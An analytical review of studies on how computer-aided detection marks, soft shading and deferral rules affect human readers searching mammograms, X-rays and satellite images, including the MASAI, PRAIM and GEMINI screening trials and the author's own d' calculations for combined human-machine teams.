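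Another experiment suggests why. When the researchers blanked out three-quarters of the X-ray around the region, the false-alarm rate fell from 43 to 29 per cent for trainees without a circle, but barely changed for those with one. The circle had apparently already led them to ignore the surrounding area, which could make them miss a tumour there.

A study of four trainees glimpsing simulated tumours is weak evidence about radiologists' daily work, but Drew and colleagues found the same pattern in 2012 in a more ordinary search, which Kneusel and Mozer describe. People looked for a letter T among Ls, against a cloudy background with the texture of a mammogram. A simulated program marked 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the other letters. When the background hid the letters, the marks made people better at finding targets in marked spots and worse at finding them elsewhere. Eye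 tracking confirmed that they searched a smaller area. Searching unmarked spots less made some sense, because the odds of a target there were only 0.25 ÷ 0.90, or 28 per cent, of what they would have been without the program, but those spots still contained a quarter of all the targets.

The effect of marks on a radiologist's performance depends on their quality. Zheng (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, tested seven radiologists on 209 digitised mammograms, without marks and with four sets of marks of varying quality. The best set, which covered 90 per cent of the abnormalities with one false mark for every two images, improved the radiologists' performance. Their performance fell as the marks got worse, and with poorer marks they missed more abnormalities in the unmarked areas.

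On paper, the commercial software of the time was about as good as Zheng's best set. One product, R2 ImageChecker, had a sensitivity of around 90 per cent and placed about two marks across each woman's four images. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied what happened when the software was wrong. They assembled 60 women's mammograms, half of them with cancer, and chose cancers the software had trouble with. Of these 30 cancers, it had marked 10 in the right place, marked 11 only in the wrong place, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others judged them without.

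| Correct decisions | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The readers with the software found 52 per cent of the cancers, compared with 68 per cent for the others. The table shows a larger loss where there was no mark, although Kneusel and Mozer cite the study as evidence that a mark in the wrong place is worse than no mark. Part of the overall drop reflects a greater reluctance to recall anyone, since the readers with the software also cleared slightly more of the healthy women. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When Alberdi and colleagues left these out, readers with the software found only 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers, while readers without it found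 54 per cent.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The first group had also used the software in an earlier trial, where the software missed far fewer cancers, and nobody warned them that it would now do worse. The software would miss cancers much less often in a clinic, so we cannot use these figures to estimate how many cancers readers there would miss because of the marks.

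Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or dismissed something they noticed because the software had not marked it. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Patient Care Online reported a study of 341 mammograms in which doctors were less likely to follow up a visible lesion when the software had left it unmarked than when they worked without the software. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) describes an experiment in which people more often mistook a cancer for a harmless lump when the mark was in the wrong place. The same laboratory found this in some, but not all, of its other experiments.

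Frequent false marks also make a mark weaker evidence of cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), the software marked 91 per cent of the cancers that earlier readers had missed, but it also put at least one mark on 82 per cent of the healthy women's mammograms. The odds of cancer were therefore only 1.1 times as high as before for a marked mammogram (0.91 ÷ 0.82), and half as high for an unmarked one. Readers could learn more from the absence of marks than from their presence, although developers had designed the marks to draw attention to cancers.

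The marks in that study also made radiologists more likely to recall women. They recalled 30.7 per cent of the women whose earlier mammograms showed only minimal signs of cancer, up from 22.3 per cent without the marks. But they also recalled 23.9 per cent of the healthy women, up from 16.9 per cent. Their ability to tell these faint cancers from normal tissue, measured by d', comes to about 0.2 with or without the marks, so the marks changed only how readily they recalled women.

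One possible remedy is to show the marks only after the reader has searched the image. Kneusel and Mozer report that Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004), in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses*, found that marks impaired performance when they appeared together with the image but had little effect when they came after a first reading. The second result is weak support for CAD, because marks that make little difference still take up the reader's time. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that American regulators nevertheless required readers to look at the image alone first, and that some researchers think this order has drawbacks of its own.

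Marks can also slow readers down. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study of colon CT scans in which marks drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner, but the readers spent longer on the scans overall.

CAD was already in wide use for mammography, and American federal health programmes were rewarding doctors for using it, when Lehman and colleagues published a large study of practising radiologists. According to Kneusel and Mozer, the study found that CAD did not improve the accuracy of mammography on any measure. This was a serious disappointment, because several laboratory studies had found a benefit. Losses elsewhere in the images could plausibly have cancelled out gains at the marked places, but an overall comparison of accuracy cannot establish that.

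The programs in these studies are older than today's neural networks, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a current product. The way people respond to a box drawn on an image may have changed less.

### Experiments with soft marks

Kneusel and Mozer thought soft marks could avoid some of this trouble. A faint colour would show people the network's uncertainty without drawing a sharp line between places worth searching and places to ignore. They ran seven experiments with paid online volunteers.

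In the first four experiments, people searched grids of handwritten digits for every 2. The higher the simulated classifier's score for a digit, the darker the digit looked. In the first, with 25 people, even a poor classifier with a d' of 0.75 seemed to help. Halfway through a 15-second trial, people had found 54 per cent of the targets with its shading and 49 per cent without any. That result is shaky because the researchers tried several measures before they found a difference. People also found 51 per cent with completely random shading, too close to 54 to rule out chance.

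The second experiment showed that the shading guided people's search. People took longer to search larger grids, but a good classifier reduced the extra time per added digit. In the third experiment, 41 people found targets faster with soft marks than with hard marks based on the same weak scores. The fourth tested whether marks made people give up too soon. Its 31 participants did not know whether a grid held zero, one or two targets, and had to decide when to stop. Better classifiers made them faster without making them miss more targets. Random shading appeared to make them miss more than no shading did.

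The satellite experiments used the real network. The volunteers were novices, but they lived in North America and knew what a McDonald's and its car park look like. Each saw 20 sample pictures before starting.

In the fifth experiment, every image contained one restaurant, and 84 people clicked until they found it. Those who tried both soft marks and no marks took 5.4 seconds with the soft marks and 9.7 without. Those who tried both soft marks and boxes took 5.2 seconds with the soft marks and 7.4 with the boxes. On average, people clicked on 3.6 wrong places with soft marks, 6.1 with boxes and 7.6 with no marks.

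Participants in that experiment could not permanently miss a target. In the sixth experiment, a third of the images had no restaurant, and the 90 participants could give up on an image. The seventh experiment used the same images with 90 new participants, who had to commit to one location, or to the answer that there was no restaurant, before learning whether they were right.

| | No marks | Boxes | Soft marks |
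|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth experiment: restaurants found | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Sixth experiment: time on an empty image | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Seventh experiment: restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Seventh experiment: mean d' | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

The detection rates in the sixth experiment are inflated, because a buzzer sounded after each wrong click and people could then try again. But the experiment did test the main complaint about boxes, which is that they make people miss more of the unboxed targets. About a quarter of the restaurants scored below the network's threshold for a box. People with boxes found these restaurants about as often as people without any marks, although earlier studies had led Kneusel and Mozer to expect them to find fewer. People with soft marks found more of them than either group, presumably because soft marks still showed some colour at scores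 too low for a box.

With soft marks, people took 20 per cent longer on empty images than they did without marks. Only a third of the images in the experiment were empty, whereas nearly all are in real satellite search. At this pace, an analyst would need about half an hour more to go through a thousand empty images.

### False alarms and d'

The seventh experiment is the one that bears on whether a person and a network together are better than either alone, because it allows for false alarms. To calculate d', Kneusel and Mozer counted false alarms per patch rather than per image. If each of the P patches in an empty image has the same independent chance FP_patch of causing a false alarm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − FP_patch)^P. This must equal 1 − FP_image, the share of empty images that people correctly pass. It follows that

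FP_patch = 1 − (1 − FP_image)^(1/P)

They set P to 100 because about that many restaurant-sized squares fit into an image.

Both kinds of mark gave a clearly higher d' than no marks. The difference between soft marks and boxes was marginal (p = .057, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100). Each person saw only eight images with a restaurant and four without in each condition, so individual scores were very noisy. Because d' can't be calculated properly from scores of 0 or 100 per cent, the researchers added an imaginary right and wrong answer to each tally. With a different adjustment, the p-value fell to .045. Since the choice of adjustment determines whether the result passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, the comparison needs repeating with more images.

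The network alone had a d' of 2.20 when its threshold was set to match people's false-alarm rate, and 2.08 when it was set to match their hit rate. People with either kind of mark therefore did better than both the network alone and people without marks. The network's d' was about 3.8 on separate test windows, but searching whole images gives it many more chances to make errors.

The published figures are inconsistent. Kneusel and Mozer report that people raised more false alarms on empty images with either kind of mark than without, but their hit rates and d' values imply fewer. A second set of d' values, calculated from everyone's answers together, gives 1.90 without marks, 2.49 with boxes and 2.70 with soft marks. Combined with hit rates of 18, 29 and 34 per cent, these correspond to false alarms on about 22, 11 and 9 per cent of empty images. At least one of the three sets of figures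 (false alarms, hit rates or d' values) must be wrong.

If the error is in the hit rates, the comparison of d' may still be sound. But if the hit rates are right and false alarms rose from 22 to 30 per cent with marks, d' would be about 2.1 with boxes and 2.3 with soft marks. The network alone, at 2.0 to 2.2 on the same basis, would then be nearly as good as the person and network together. This uncertainty weakens the best-known evidence that people and software search satellite images better together.

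### How good a team could be

The following calculation, which is not in Kneusel and Mozer's paper, uses the published d' values as they stand to estimate how much better the team could have done.

Suppose that a person's impression of each place is a number, x_h, that varies along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is higher by d'_h at targets than elsewhere. The network's score, x_m, behaves in the same way with its own d'_m. If the two vary independently, the best way to combine them is a sum that gives more weight to the better searcher:

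S = d'_h × x_h + d'_m × x_m

At a target, the average of S is higher by d'_h² + d'_m². The standard deviation of S is the square root of that same quantity. Dividing the first by the second gives the d' of the team:

d'_team = √(d'_h² + d'_m²)

For the restaurant search, this is √(2.07² + 2.20²), or about 3.0. People with soft marks reached 2.60, achieving about half of the possible improvement over the network alone. People with boxes reached 2.45, achieving a little under a third.

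The ceiling is lower if the two tend to be wrong about the same places. If ρ is the correlation between their impressions, among targets and among non-targets alike, the formula becomes

d'_team = √[(d'_h² + d'_m² − 2ρ × d'_h × d'_m) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

| Correlation (ρ) | Best possible d' for the team |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.02 |
| 0.20 | 2.76 |
| 0.35 | 2.60 |
| 0.50 | 2.47 |
| 0.80 | 2.26 |

If the correlation between people's errors and the network's errors was 0.35, people using soft marks were already performing as well as possible, and no better display could help them. If it was close to zero, they got only half of the benefit the network offered. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because nobody measured the correlation. A designer would need to know it, since a clearer display could help only in the second case. Improving performance in the first case would require a network that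 makes different mistakes.

The formula also implies that a team that combines its evidence perfectly is never worse than its better member, however strongly their errors are correlated, because it can always ignore the weaker member. A team that does worse than its better member is therefore using the evidence badly.

### Who benefits from marks

This may have happened to some people in an experiment by Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), reported in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*. The 120 observers searched computer-generated outdoor scenes, each with 20 small figures, for people holding weapons. Each scene had between zero and three of these targets. In some sessions, a neural network drew a red box around each figure it classified as armed and a blue box around each it classified as unarmed. The researchers then divided the observers into two groups by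 whether they had found more or fewer targets than the network in their first session.

| | d' alone | d' with the network | Ceiling if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger observers | 2.84 | 3.13 | 4.0 |
| Weaker observers | 2.42 | 2.62 | 3.7 |
| Network | 2.78 | | |

The ceilings come from the formula above, which Deza and colleagues did not use. The stronger observers did better with the network's help than they or the network did alone. The weaker observers also improved with its help, but they were still less accurate than the network alone.

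The weaker observers' shortfall of 0.16 is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also ran a stricter test, comparing the second sessions of people who had just been given the network with those of people who still worked alone, and found no significant difference in d'. The evidence is stronger for false alarms, which fell in both groups when the network helped. Kneusel and Mozer report the opposite for their boxes. One possible reason is that Deza and colleagues' display also showed which figures the network classified as harmless, so observers had a reason to dismiss a false suspicion as well as a reason to look.

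The network also changed how people worked. With its boxes on the screen, observers' eyes typically reached a target by the third place they looked. The weaker observers spent less time on each image when they had the network, about 9 seconds compared with 14 for the stronger observers, and got through more images in a session. A manager who counted images per hour would have seen the most benefit among the observers whose judgement added least to the network's results.

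To justify keeping a human in the loop, the person and the software together must do better than the software alone. If people merely do better with the software than without it, that justifies buying the software but not keeping the person. The stronger observers working with the software did better than the software alone, but the weaker ones apparently did not. As networks improve, fewer people will improve on the software's results unless they also get better at judging when to overrule it.

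### Marks for experts

Kneusel and Mozer left open how much experts would gain from either kind of mark. A distracting display can harm experts more, because they already know where to look, but they may be better at recognising a false mark. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar advantage for graded marks in 2016, but their participants searched clusters of coloured dots, a task even less like a professional's work.

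The closest evidence from medical imaging concerns interactive CAD, which shows a score for a place in the image only when the reader asks about it. Because it marks nothing in advance, it doesn't draw the reader away from the rest of the image. Kneusel and Mozer cite a 2013 study by Hupse and colleagues in which readers told cancers from other findings better with such a tool than with traditional marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out two weaknesses in that comparison. Cancers were common in the test, and people search differently when targets are rare. Readers also saw some of the mammograms more than once, which tends to improve performance.

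Sabo and Sarno note in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems* that few studies have directly compared different displays, especially for breast tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography that they expect to overtake the ordinary kind. They compared three existing types of computer-aided detection on mock tomosynthesis images.

Newer mammography tools often outline a suspicious place and give it a score, which puts them between boxes and soft marks. Radiologists can see how confident the software is, but only about the places it has outlined. In the European Society of Breast Imaging's example, such a tool led more radiologists to recall a woman with cancer. This is a single case chosen to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show whether the tool would also lead them to recall healthy women.

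Marks can come from the reader's own gaze instead of a classifier. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tracked readers' eyes as they searched chest X-rays, then circled the places where their gaze had rested for more than a second and asked them to look again. As Krupinski and colleagues recount, readers found 20 per cent more tumours and raised 27 per cent fewer false alarms than when they looked again without circles. The method works because people look longer at a tumour they fail to report (2.4 seconds on average) than at normal tissue (0.5 seconds).

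Gaze-based circles and interactive CAD help only if the reader has looked at the right place. If the reader never looks at the target, the software has to point to a place the reader has not considered, and the reader may then search the rest of the image less carefully.

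## Dividing images between human readers and software

Software can also help by changing who reads an image, without marking the image itself. Most of the evidence comes from European breast screening, where two people read each image, so a programme can drop one reader without leaving any image unread.

### How the cases flow

In the simplest arrangement, software replaces the second reader, so one radiologist and the program each assess every examination. If neither flags it, the woman returns to routine screening. If either does, radiologists discuss it at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall her.

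Triage sends only high-scoring examinations to two readers and the rest to one, so the number of readings saved depends on the cutoff score. If a tenth of examinations go to two readers, examining 1,000 women takes 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, not counting consensus meetings.

A screening programme whose main aim is to catch missed cancers can keep both radiologists and have someone recheck any examination that they both passed but the software flagged. This adds work and can only increase recalls, so its value depends on how many cancers the extra read finds.

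Under deferral, the software makes some of the decisions. It might pass examinations with very low scores, recall women with very high scores and send the uncertain cases in between to a radiologist, so no person would read some of the images. In a more cautious version, the software only labels the clear cases, and radiologists still read every image.

### When a case should go to a person

Deferral needs a rule that works case by case. Send the case to a person when

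software's expected cost of error > person's expected cost of error + cost of reading

*MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on screening for the eye disease glaucoma, uses this comparison and also limits the share of cases that go to experts. An expected cost is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm costs 1 unit, a missed cancer 100 and a reading 0.02.

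| | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
| Software's decision | Pass | Pass | Recall |
| Software's expected cost of error | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Cancers the person would miss | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Healthy women the person would recall | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| Person's expected cost of error | 0.02 | 0.65 | 2.70 |
| The same, plus the reading | 0.04 | 0.67 | 2.72 |
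| Who should decide | Software | Person | Software |

A person who read the images that the software scores low would catch half of the very few cancers among them, but would recall enough healthy women to cancel the benefit. With high-scoring images, the person might overrule a correct alarm.

The result depends heavily on the weight of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm. If a missed cancer counts as more than about 300 false alarms, the low-scoring examinations should go to a person as well. No dataset can supply that weight, because it is a judgement about what people will put up with to avoid a missed cancer.

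A screening programme must also use past cases to estimate how often cancer occurs at each software score and how often a person is right about images with that score. A reader's overall sensitivity isn't enough, because a reader who finds 74 per cent of all cancers may find very few of the cancers that the software scores low.

### CoDoC and its limits

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, an early attempt to apply such a rule to medical images, developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC uses the score from an existing diagnostic program, not the image itself, to decide whether to accept that program's answer or pass the case to clinicians. A hospital could therefore add it to a commercial product that it cannot alter.

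CoDoC sets the rule from three facts about each past case: the software's score, the clinician's reading and whether the patient had the disease. It estimates how the scores are distributed among diseased and healthy patients, separately for cases the clinician judged correctly and cases the clinician got wrong. From these distributions, it calculates the clinician's advantage over the software at every score, and it defers to the clinician wherever that advantage is positive. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity, like the weight given to a miss in the example above.

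Cancers are rare, so the curves are based on few cases. In one American dataset, CoDoC had only 26 cancers to learn from. With so few, many different cut-off scores fit the past cases equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths the curves to choose between them, and on that small dataset it did better than a direct search for the best cut-offs.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the rule on old records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. Double reading with arbitration had found 67.6 per cent of the cancers with a specificity of 96.1 per cent. CoDoC, with double reading for the deferred cases, would have found 68.3 per cent with a specificity of 96.9 per cent. That means 31 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women instead of 39, a fall of about a fifth, although the figure in the paper's summary is a quarter. Human readings would have dropped from 2.1 to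 0.7 per woman, because about two-thirds of the examinations would have had no human reader.

In that test, the researchers combined the software's scores with decisions that radiologists had made years before, so no radiologist worked with CoDoC. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical". The radiologists had read the ordinary mix of cases, in which about 16 women in 1,000 had cancer. If software removed the clear cases, cancer would be much more common among the rest, and people read images differently when targets are common. The old decisions may therefore be a poor guide to how the same radiologists would read the deferred cases.

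The rule for deferring to a radiologist based on the software's score also cannot help if people are no better than the software at any score. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka. It raised specificity by between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points for three programs, but a human had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four people. It gave no improvement for the two best programs. It still barely improved on them when the researchers let the rule use up to ten separate bands of scores and fitted it to the same cases they tested it on.

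The rule can still work on a new population, but it needs new data. The English mammogram program performed worse on American women. CoDoC recovered some of the loss after the researchers retuned it on local examinations, which included 139 cancers. Each of those examinations needed a confirmed outcome. An analyst searching satellite images would struggle to assemble a comparable set because the records leave out undiscovered sites.

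Readers' performance also changes, even within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. At those rates, they would recall 173 of every 1,000 healthy women in the early morning and 283 in the late morning. A rule based on their average performance would send them too many cases late in the morning and too few early on. Mou and colleagues propose a rule that tracks whether the reader's recent answers were right, and it outperformed fixed rules in tests with simulated readers. In breast screening, however, evidence of a missed cancer may take two years to arrive, which is too late to show that a reader is tiring.

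Deferral has worked less well with real radiologists than with simulated ones. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays, each read by up to ten radiologists with and without software. The software alone was right 92.0 per cent of the time, radiologists alone 91.9 per cent and radiologists with the software's help 92.3 per cent. A deferral rule that chose between the software and an unaided radiologist was right 92.0 per cent of the time, the same as the software alone.

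Accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent when the rule had a third option of sending the case to a radiologist along with the software's opinion. The rule sent 38 per cent of cases to a person. But Sun and colleagues had to average the radiologists into one hypothetical reader, because different people had read different images. A rule based only on the disease in question, not the image, did as well as any. It had apparently learned whether the software or the radiologists were better at each disease, which is useful but doesn't identify the hard cases.

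### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, tested a division of labour between software and human readers with real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to software-supported reading or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the cases were routed.

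A program called Transpara gave each examination in the software group a score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations should get each score.

| Score | Risk | Human readers | What the software showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low | One | The score |
| 8–9 | Intermediate | One | The score and marks on suspicious places |
| 10 | High | Two | The score and marks on suspicious places |

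The program also labelled about the top 1 per cent as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only after reading the images. They could send any difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. Only 7.2 per cent of examinations scored 10 and went to two readers.

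| | Software-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

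Radiologists in the software group did 44 per cent fewer readings, found 29 per cent more cancers and raised almost exactly the same number of false alarms. Hernström and colleagues had reported a 20 per cent increase in cancers found among the first 80,000 women. They suggest that the increase grew because the radiologists were learning to use the software and perhaps coming to trust it more.

The trial mainly tested whether the new method would increase interval cancers. The investigators had decided beforehand to count it as no worse than double reading if it produced at most 20 per cent more of them. Gommers and colleagues found 12 per cent fewer, with a margin of error from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The method therefore passed narrowly, and the 12 per cent difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer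 aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the reduction as established, although the trial did not establish it.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret, because the software group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355. Two random groups of the same size should have had about the same number of tumours at the start. If we assume 355 cancers in each group and count only the interval cancers as misses, sensitivity with the software is about 77 per cent. The rest of the apparent gain comes from cancers that would not have been found within two years without the software.

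MASAI has other weaknesses. The radiologists knew which group they were reading because the software's scores were on the screen. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which one to read. The trial also tested the triage, scores and marks together, so it can't show which of them accounted for the extra cancers detected. Hernström and colleagues hoped the scores would make radiologists more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones, but the trial can't show how much the scores influenced them.

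### PRAIM and the radiologists who chose

The German PRAIM study was over four times as large as MASAI, and two radiologists still read every examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists reading the mammograms. The software labelled 57 per cent of examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5 per cent to be normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or dismiss the alert.

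The software's safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists dismissed had cancer.

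Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. An examination belonged to the software group if at least one of its two readers had used the software. Many radiologists used the new viewer to get quickly through the examinations labelled normal, then went back to their old viewer for the harder ones, partly because the new one at first could not zoom in on all four images together. This left the comparison group with a disproportionate share of the cancers. The researchers called the bias severe and replaced their planned analysis with one that gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software.

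| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The headline figures, 6.7 against 5.7, come from the adjusted analysis. The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancers detected and changed the recall rate from clearly higher to slightly lower, presumably because the radiologists who used the software most also recalled more women in general.

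To check the result, Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for more characteristics of the women, used other statistical methods, and ran the analysis on a pretend intervention, where it correctly found almost no effect. These checks make a large remaining bias less likely, but they can't rule one out, because a radiologist might choose a viewer for reasons the data didn't record. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, the company that makes the software. PRAIM supports MASAI with evidence from a wider range of hospitals and machines, but it would not be enough on its own.

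### Replacing one reader, or adding one

ScreenTrustCAD tested software as a second reader. Two radiologists and the software all read the mammograms of about 55,600 Swedish women, and the radiologists did not know what the software had found. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus meeting, so the researchers could work out what each combination would have caught. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus software would have found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 per cent fewer recalls. The calculation assumes that a radiologist reads just as carefully when no colleague is there to catch a miss.

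The Scottish GEMINI study, reported by de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, combined a real extra read with simulations. It ran a program alongside routine double reading for 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. The program flagged 1,345 women whom the radiologists had not recalled. Reviewers looked at these cases again, mostly for under half a minute each, and recalled 55 women. Eleven of them had cancer, which raised the number of cancers detected from 106 to 117. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, where readers decided not to recall them.

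The extra read added 6 per cent to the workload. To offset this, de Vries and colleagues simulated a form of triage in which the software replaces the second reader only when the software and the first reader both classify a case as not needing recall. Together, the two changes would have found all 117 cancers and reduced the number of readings by 31 per cent if one person reviewed the flagged cases, or by 19 per cent if three did.

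GEMINI compared 17 such workflows, some of which cut readings by over 40 per cent but recalled more women. The savings are all simulated and apply only to women whose images the program could handle. The program rejected about one examination in ten as outside its intended use, and a computer fault kept 29 per cent of the women's images from reaching it.

### How much time this saves

A 44 per cent cut in readings frees less than 44 per cent of a radiologist's time, because triage removes mostly the easy readings and radiologists also have other work. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 67 seconds on the rest.

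In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated how much time software could save radiologists at all 16 breast centres in Norway. Allowing a generous one minute per reading, they calculated that double reading the country's 247,000 examinations in 2024 took 6.5 full-time years of work, only 9 per cent of its breast radiologists' total. Replacing one of the two readers with software would save half of that, or 4.5 per cent of the radiologists' time.

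More recalls could cancel the time saved, since Hovda and colleagues assume that each recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time. On their figures, the saving disappears if the recall rate rises from 3.2 to about 4.8 per cent. In MASAI, the 83 additional recalls would take 83 hours, far less than the roughly 800 hours saved by avoiding 48,444 readings at a minute each. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of the software may be the cancers it helps to find.

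### More cancers found, but which ones?

Finding more cancers does not always help women, because some of those cancers would never have caused symptoms or death. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, report that estimates of its frequency range from about 10 to over 50 per cent, depending on the method. Unlike a woman with a false alarm, who eventually learns that she is healthy, an overdiagnosed woman is treated and nobody can tell her afterwards that she didn't need it.

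In MASAI, the software group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer in the following two years. Most of the other 65 must be either cancers that radiologists found early, which would have turned up at a later screening, or cancers that would never have mattered. (Some of the gap may also be chance.)

Hernström and colleagues argue that the extra cancers are mostly ones worth finding. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, meaning they had spread into the surrounding tissue, and these were mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which are still confined to where they began and may never spread. Each group had three low-grade tumours of the main in situ type, and over half of the increase in that type was high-grade. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also interprets the results as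 a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the grade that looks least aggressive under the microscope. Some of these women may have gained little from an early diagnosis. The next screening round should help to settle the matter, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in that group if the software mostly brought diagnoses forward.

Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM, where in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, accounting for over half of the total increase. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but say that some of the in situ cancers might otherwise have become invasive before the next screening, and that two to three years of follow-up will show how many.

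None of these studies has shown that software-supported screening saves lives. Interval cancers are a reasonable substitute measure for now, because they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues report fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59) with the software, but they present these figures only as descriptive. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told ecancer that researchers still need results from further screening rounds and studies of cost, and that programmes introducing the software should monitor it continuously. Schiaffino and colleagues also recommend close monitoring.

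MASAI also took place in one region of one country, with one make of mammography machine, one program and mostly experienced radiologists. It did not record ethnicity, though Hernström and colleagues reply that up to 35 per cent of the women in the area come from immigrant backgrounds. PRAIM included five makes of machine and a wide range of radiologists, which addresses part of the objection. De Vries and colleagues point to Denmark, where one region already uses software routinely and has reported a third less reading, a fifth fewer recalls and one more cancer found per 1,000 women. But Sweden, Germany, Scotland and Denmark all have organised programmes with double reading. In a Korean study where only one radiologist read each mammogram, software support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000, but there was no second reading for it to replace.

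### One reader fewer, or none

All these studies compare one reading arrangement with another. MASAI compared software plus about 1.15 human readings per woman with 2.07 human readings per woman without software. Its results are good evidence that a programme with double reading can do without the second reader for more than nine women in ten. MASAI had no group whose images were read by software alone, so it cannot show whether the remaining reader is necessary.

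Jessie Gommers, the final MASAI paper's first author, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists, because the method still requires at least one. She is right, but that requirement was part of the trial's design, not a finding. The trial can't be used to argue for full automation either, because a radiologist still looked at every image, and a 44 per cent reduction in readings under that condition is little evidence about a 100 per cent reduction.

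Hernström and colleagues offer better evidence for keeping the remaining reader. Radiologists recalled only 39 per cent of the women whom the software had labelled extra-high risk, so without their judgement there might have been many more false alarms. But the investigators chose the score bands to sort examinations between readers. A program working alone would need its own threshold for recall, which MASAI did not test. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that it had labelled normal, so they caught some of its misses, though very few.

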